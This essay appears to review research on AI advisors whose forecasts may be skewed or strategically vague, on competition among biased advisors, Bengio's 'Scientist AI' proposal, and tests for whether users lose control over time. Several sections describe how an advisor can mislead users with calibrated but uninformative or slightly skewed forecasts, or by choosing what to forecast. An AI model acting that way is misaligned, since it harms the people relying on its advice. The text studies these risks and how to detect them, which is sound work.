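In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study an advisor that may skew its forecasts as long as its calibration error stays within a set limit. The usual measure of this error is the average of |κ(p) − p|, where κ(p) is how often the event happens when the advisor reports p. In one of their examples, the event has a 30% chance in half of the cases and a 90% chance in the other half. An advisor that reports 40% for the first half and 70% for the second is off by 10 and 20 points, so its average error is 0.15.

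Suppose a company supplies the radiology manager's forecasts and earns a fee for every scanner slot she holds. She holds a slot if the forecast chance of a clot is at least 10%. (At exactly 10% she is indifferent, and Feng and Tang assume that an indifferent user does what the advisor prefers.) Honest forecasts lead her to hold 20 slots per 100 patients. But the company can forecast 10% for everyone with a 4% or 30% chance, and for 16 of the 40 patients with no chance. Those 76 patients have 7.6 clots among them, and the other 24 correctly get 0%, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

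| Forecasts | Average calibration error | Slots held per 100 patients | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 |
| Honest | 0 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Vague but perfectly calibrated | 0 | 76 | 7.6 |
| Slightly skewed | 0.01 | 86 | 8.6 |
| More skewed | 0.024 | 100 | 10.0 |

The vague forecasts remove all the benefit of the advice, and the company gets the same result as if it had recommended a slot for those 76 patients. If the forecasts are allowed an average error of one percentage point, the company can add ten more healthy patients to the 10% group. With 2.4 points, it can give everyone a 10% forecast. The manager then does worse than she would with no advice, because she believes the forecasts. If she knew how the company produced them, she could ignore them and lose only 7.6.

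Feng and Tang show how an advisor would best skew its forecasts when its gain depends only on how users react to them. It exaggerates high chances, understates low ones and is accurate in between. The scanner company only needs to exaggerate. Feng and Tang assume the advisor knows the true chances, so the company would have to know them too. A tighter limit on error doesn't always help the user. In one of their examples, she is better off when some error is allowed than with perfect calibration.

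A calibration check would not detect the vague forecasts, so the hospital also has to measure how informative they are. It could compare the manager's average loss using these forecasts with her average loss using another supplier's. It could also check calibration within groups of patients, which would reveal the vagueness if symptoms distinguish patients with a 30% chance from the others.

With only one such advisor, a user's gain is limited even if she reasons perfectly. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider a user who answers several yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The advisor has the answers, and its objective is to make her guess "yes" as often as possible. Their main theorem implies that when the advisor uses its best strategy, she still makes, on average, at least half as many mistakes as she would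 with no advice.

The proof uses a simple strategy that is always open to the advisor, which is to send the user the true answers and a second set drawn at random from her prior beliefs, without identifying which is which. Where the two sets agree, she learns the answer. Where they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so she may as well guess "yes". If the answer to a question is "yes" with probability p, she wrongly guesses "yes" with probability p(1 − p). That is at least half her error rate without advice, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The advisor's best strategy produces at least as many "yes" guesses in total, so it causes at least as many mistakes.

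If the questions are unrelated, the user gains nothing from the advice, as in the apple seller example. Related questions make it harder for the advisor to mislead her about each one separately. In an example with six related questions, she can get 26% more answers right than without advice.

### Competition among advisors

A user may do better with several biased advisors than with one. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. The biases can cancel out if every relevant company takes part.

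Write ℓ for the doctor's losses and ℓ_i for those of company i. The condition is that some weighted average of the companies' losses comes close to the doctor's, apart from a constant c. For every action a and outcome y,

|Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(a, y) + c − ℓ(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where the weights w_i are not negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two companies, and each subtracts 10 points from the patient's loss when the doctor prescribes its drug. If she must prescribe one of the two drugs, the average of the companies' losses is always the patient's loss minus 5. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0, although neither company shares her aims.

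Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor's expected loss is then at most 2ε higher than with a perfectly aligned advisor. This holds in any equilibrium, that is, whenever no company can gain by changing only its own advisor. In the proof, any one company could switch to an advisor that tells the doctor everything she needs, and she would then make the best decision. No company gains by switching, so each does at least as well in equilibrium as it would with full disclosure. Averaging over the companies with the weights above shows that the doctor does too, to within 2ε.

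Competition can't remove a bias that all the companies share. For example, if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, both companies favour a drug over no drug. The smallest possible ε is then 2.5, so the theorem allows an extra loss of up to 5 points, which is the bias left after averaging the two companies' losses.

The theorem also assumes that the doctor knows how each advisor behaves and uses them all in the best possible way. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in a version where she evaluates the advisors and then uses only the best one, as a hospital might before signing a contract.

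To test whether the condition is realistic, they asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then reworded its instructions in up to 100 ways to create imperfect copies. A weighted average of the copies matched the original much better than any single copy did. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. When they simulated the version where the user picks one advisor, the user did at least as well as the theory predicted. These results make the condition plausible for advisors whose errors differ, but models trained on similar data may well share biases. The results also don't show that real companies would reach such an equilibrium.

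### What users want

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov asked people how much guidance they wanted on health and finance. According to a blog post, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, people preferred an AI to give them the options and leave the choice to them, but wanted a human expert to recommend an option as well. Wiesenfeld and Nov suggest that people assign different roles to AI and human experts.

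These preferences are about hypothetical advice, and Wiesenfeld and Nov point out that many people nevertheless use AI systems that decide for them. They also cite research in which people were more likely to follow a human's advice than an AI's, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. A chatbot that seems human could therefore make people more willing to take its advice without giving them more control. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* notes that studies conflict on whether people prefer advice from humans or AI.

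*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports more specific objections from interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses in intensive care at a Bristol hospital. One doctor said, "I'm really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system", and wanted to see the data and make the decision personally. Participants thought staff would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

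But the same doctor worried that a clinician given a list of three options might think only about those and miss a fourth. The clinician would then lose some control over the options, even though nobody forced the choice. Another doctor would trust a list of factors in favour of discharging a patient more than a system that kept flagging patients as ready to leave. Staff also rely on what they can see from the end of the bed, which the computer may not record.

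Clark and colleagues spoke to only seven people, for about 35 minutes, and none was a senior consultant. Other clinicians want more direction, like the physician who complained about the label "medium risk". People may also dislike the format that helps them most, which in the sepsis experiment appeared to be a single recommendation. A hospital that chooses a format by preference alone could lose some accuracy, but staff may not use a system that ignores their preferences.

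### An AI that answers but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical way to keep people in control. They fear that highly capable AI agents could pursue goals that people did not choose and escape human control. Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty, so the system would answer with probabilities.

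This applies the case for reporting probabilities to the design of the advisor as well as the format of its advice. The user would supply the values and choose the action. If the design worked, the AI would have no reason to skew its forecasts as the scanner company does, though the company running the AI still might have one.

One objection is that an advisor can also steer people through the choice of what to forecast. Suppose it reports only that, if the 70/26/4 patient has an infection, there is a 73% chance it is viral and a 27% chance it is bacterial. A doctor who sees this sends the patient home, because nothing reminds her of the 4% chance of a clot. Whoever chose the question has influenced her decision, even though both figures are correct.

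An AI that answers only the user's questions lets her choose which outcomes to consider, but this gives her only partial control. She can't ask about an illness she hasn't thought of, and a busy doctor will mostly look at whatever the screen shows by default. If the advisor volunteers outcomes she has overlooked, it needs some idea of which ones matter, which depends on the losses involved. Its answers can also change what happens, as when a survival forecast leads doctors to withhold radiotherapy.

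Bengio and colleagues also suggest using their system as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Someone has to choose the threshold. The 70/26/4 patient has a 4% chance of a clot, so a 3% limit would block sending them home, while a 5% limit would allow it. The forecasts are the same under both limits, so choosing between them is a value judgment. A guardrail also removes options, so it can cause counterfactual harm.

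### Evidence of losing control over time

A user might keep all formal control but gradually stop using it. Most of the experiments described so far were too short to detect this. The Utrecht trial lasted two years, but it measured prescribing and sickness, not whether physicians could still judge the risk for themselves.

A study of chess players suggests how a user might lose control within a single game. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* distinguishes action signals, which recommend a move, from attention signals, which only call for attention. Players performed worse after following action signals, even though the AI's recommendations were highly accurate. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. It probably occurs because a strong move can lead to a position that the player would not have reached alone and doesn't know how to handle.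 Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals, while weaker players gained less from them. A doctor who starts an unfamiliar treatment on an AI's advice could similarly come to depend on it for the next step.

In a hospital, the obvious warning sign would be that doctors refuse less advice than before, but this could also mean that they have learned when to trust it. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong:

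| | Wrong advice refused (of 10) | Right advice refused (of 90) | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A year later, if she has learned when to trust it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A year later, if she has stopped checking | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The total falls by half either way, so the hospital can tell the two situations apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. It could, for example, include simulated cases with known answers in doctors' training.

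It could also withhold the advice in randomly chosen simulated cases and compare the doctors with colleagues who have never used the advisor. If the doctors have become worse than those colleagues at diagnosing without advice, they are less able to check the advisor, even if they still make good decisions with its help.

To test control over values, researchers need cases that differ only in what the patient cares about. A doctor who applies the patient's losses should admit most patients with a 4% chance of a clot, but give antibiotics to one with advanced cancer who minds a missed clot much less. If she makes that distinction in her first month but admits both kinds of patient a year later, she may have adopted the advisor's losses. To test control over options, researchers could ask doctors to list the treatments they are considering before they see any advice, and check whether the lists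 become shorter or more like the advisor's over the year.

An exchange of several rounds needs a further test of control, because early messages can shape the rest. Researchers could have the user change her goal halfway through, for instance after learning that the patient wants to avoid hospital. If the later advice still serves the old goal, she has lost control over what the advice is for, even though she can still reject each message.
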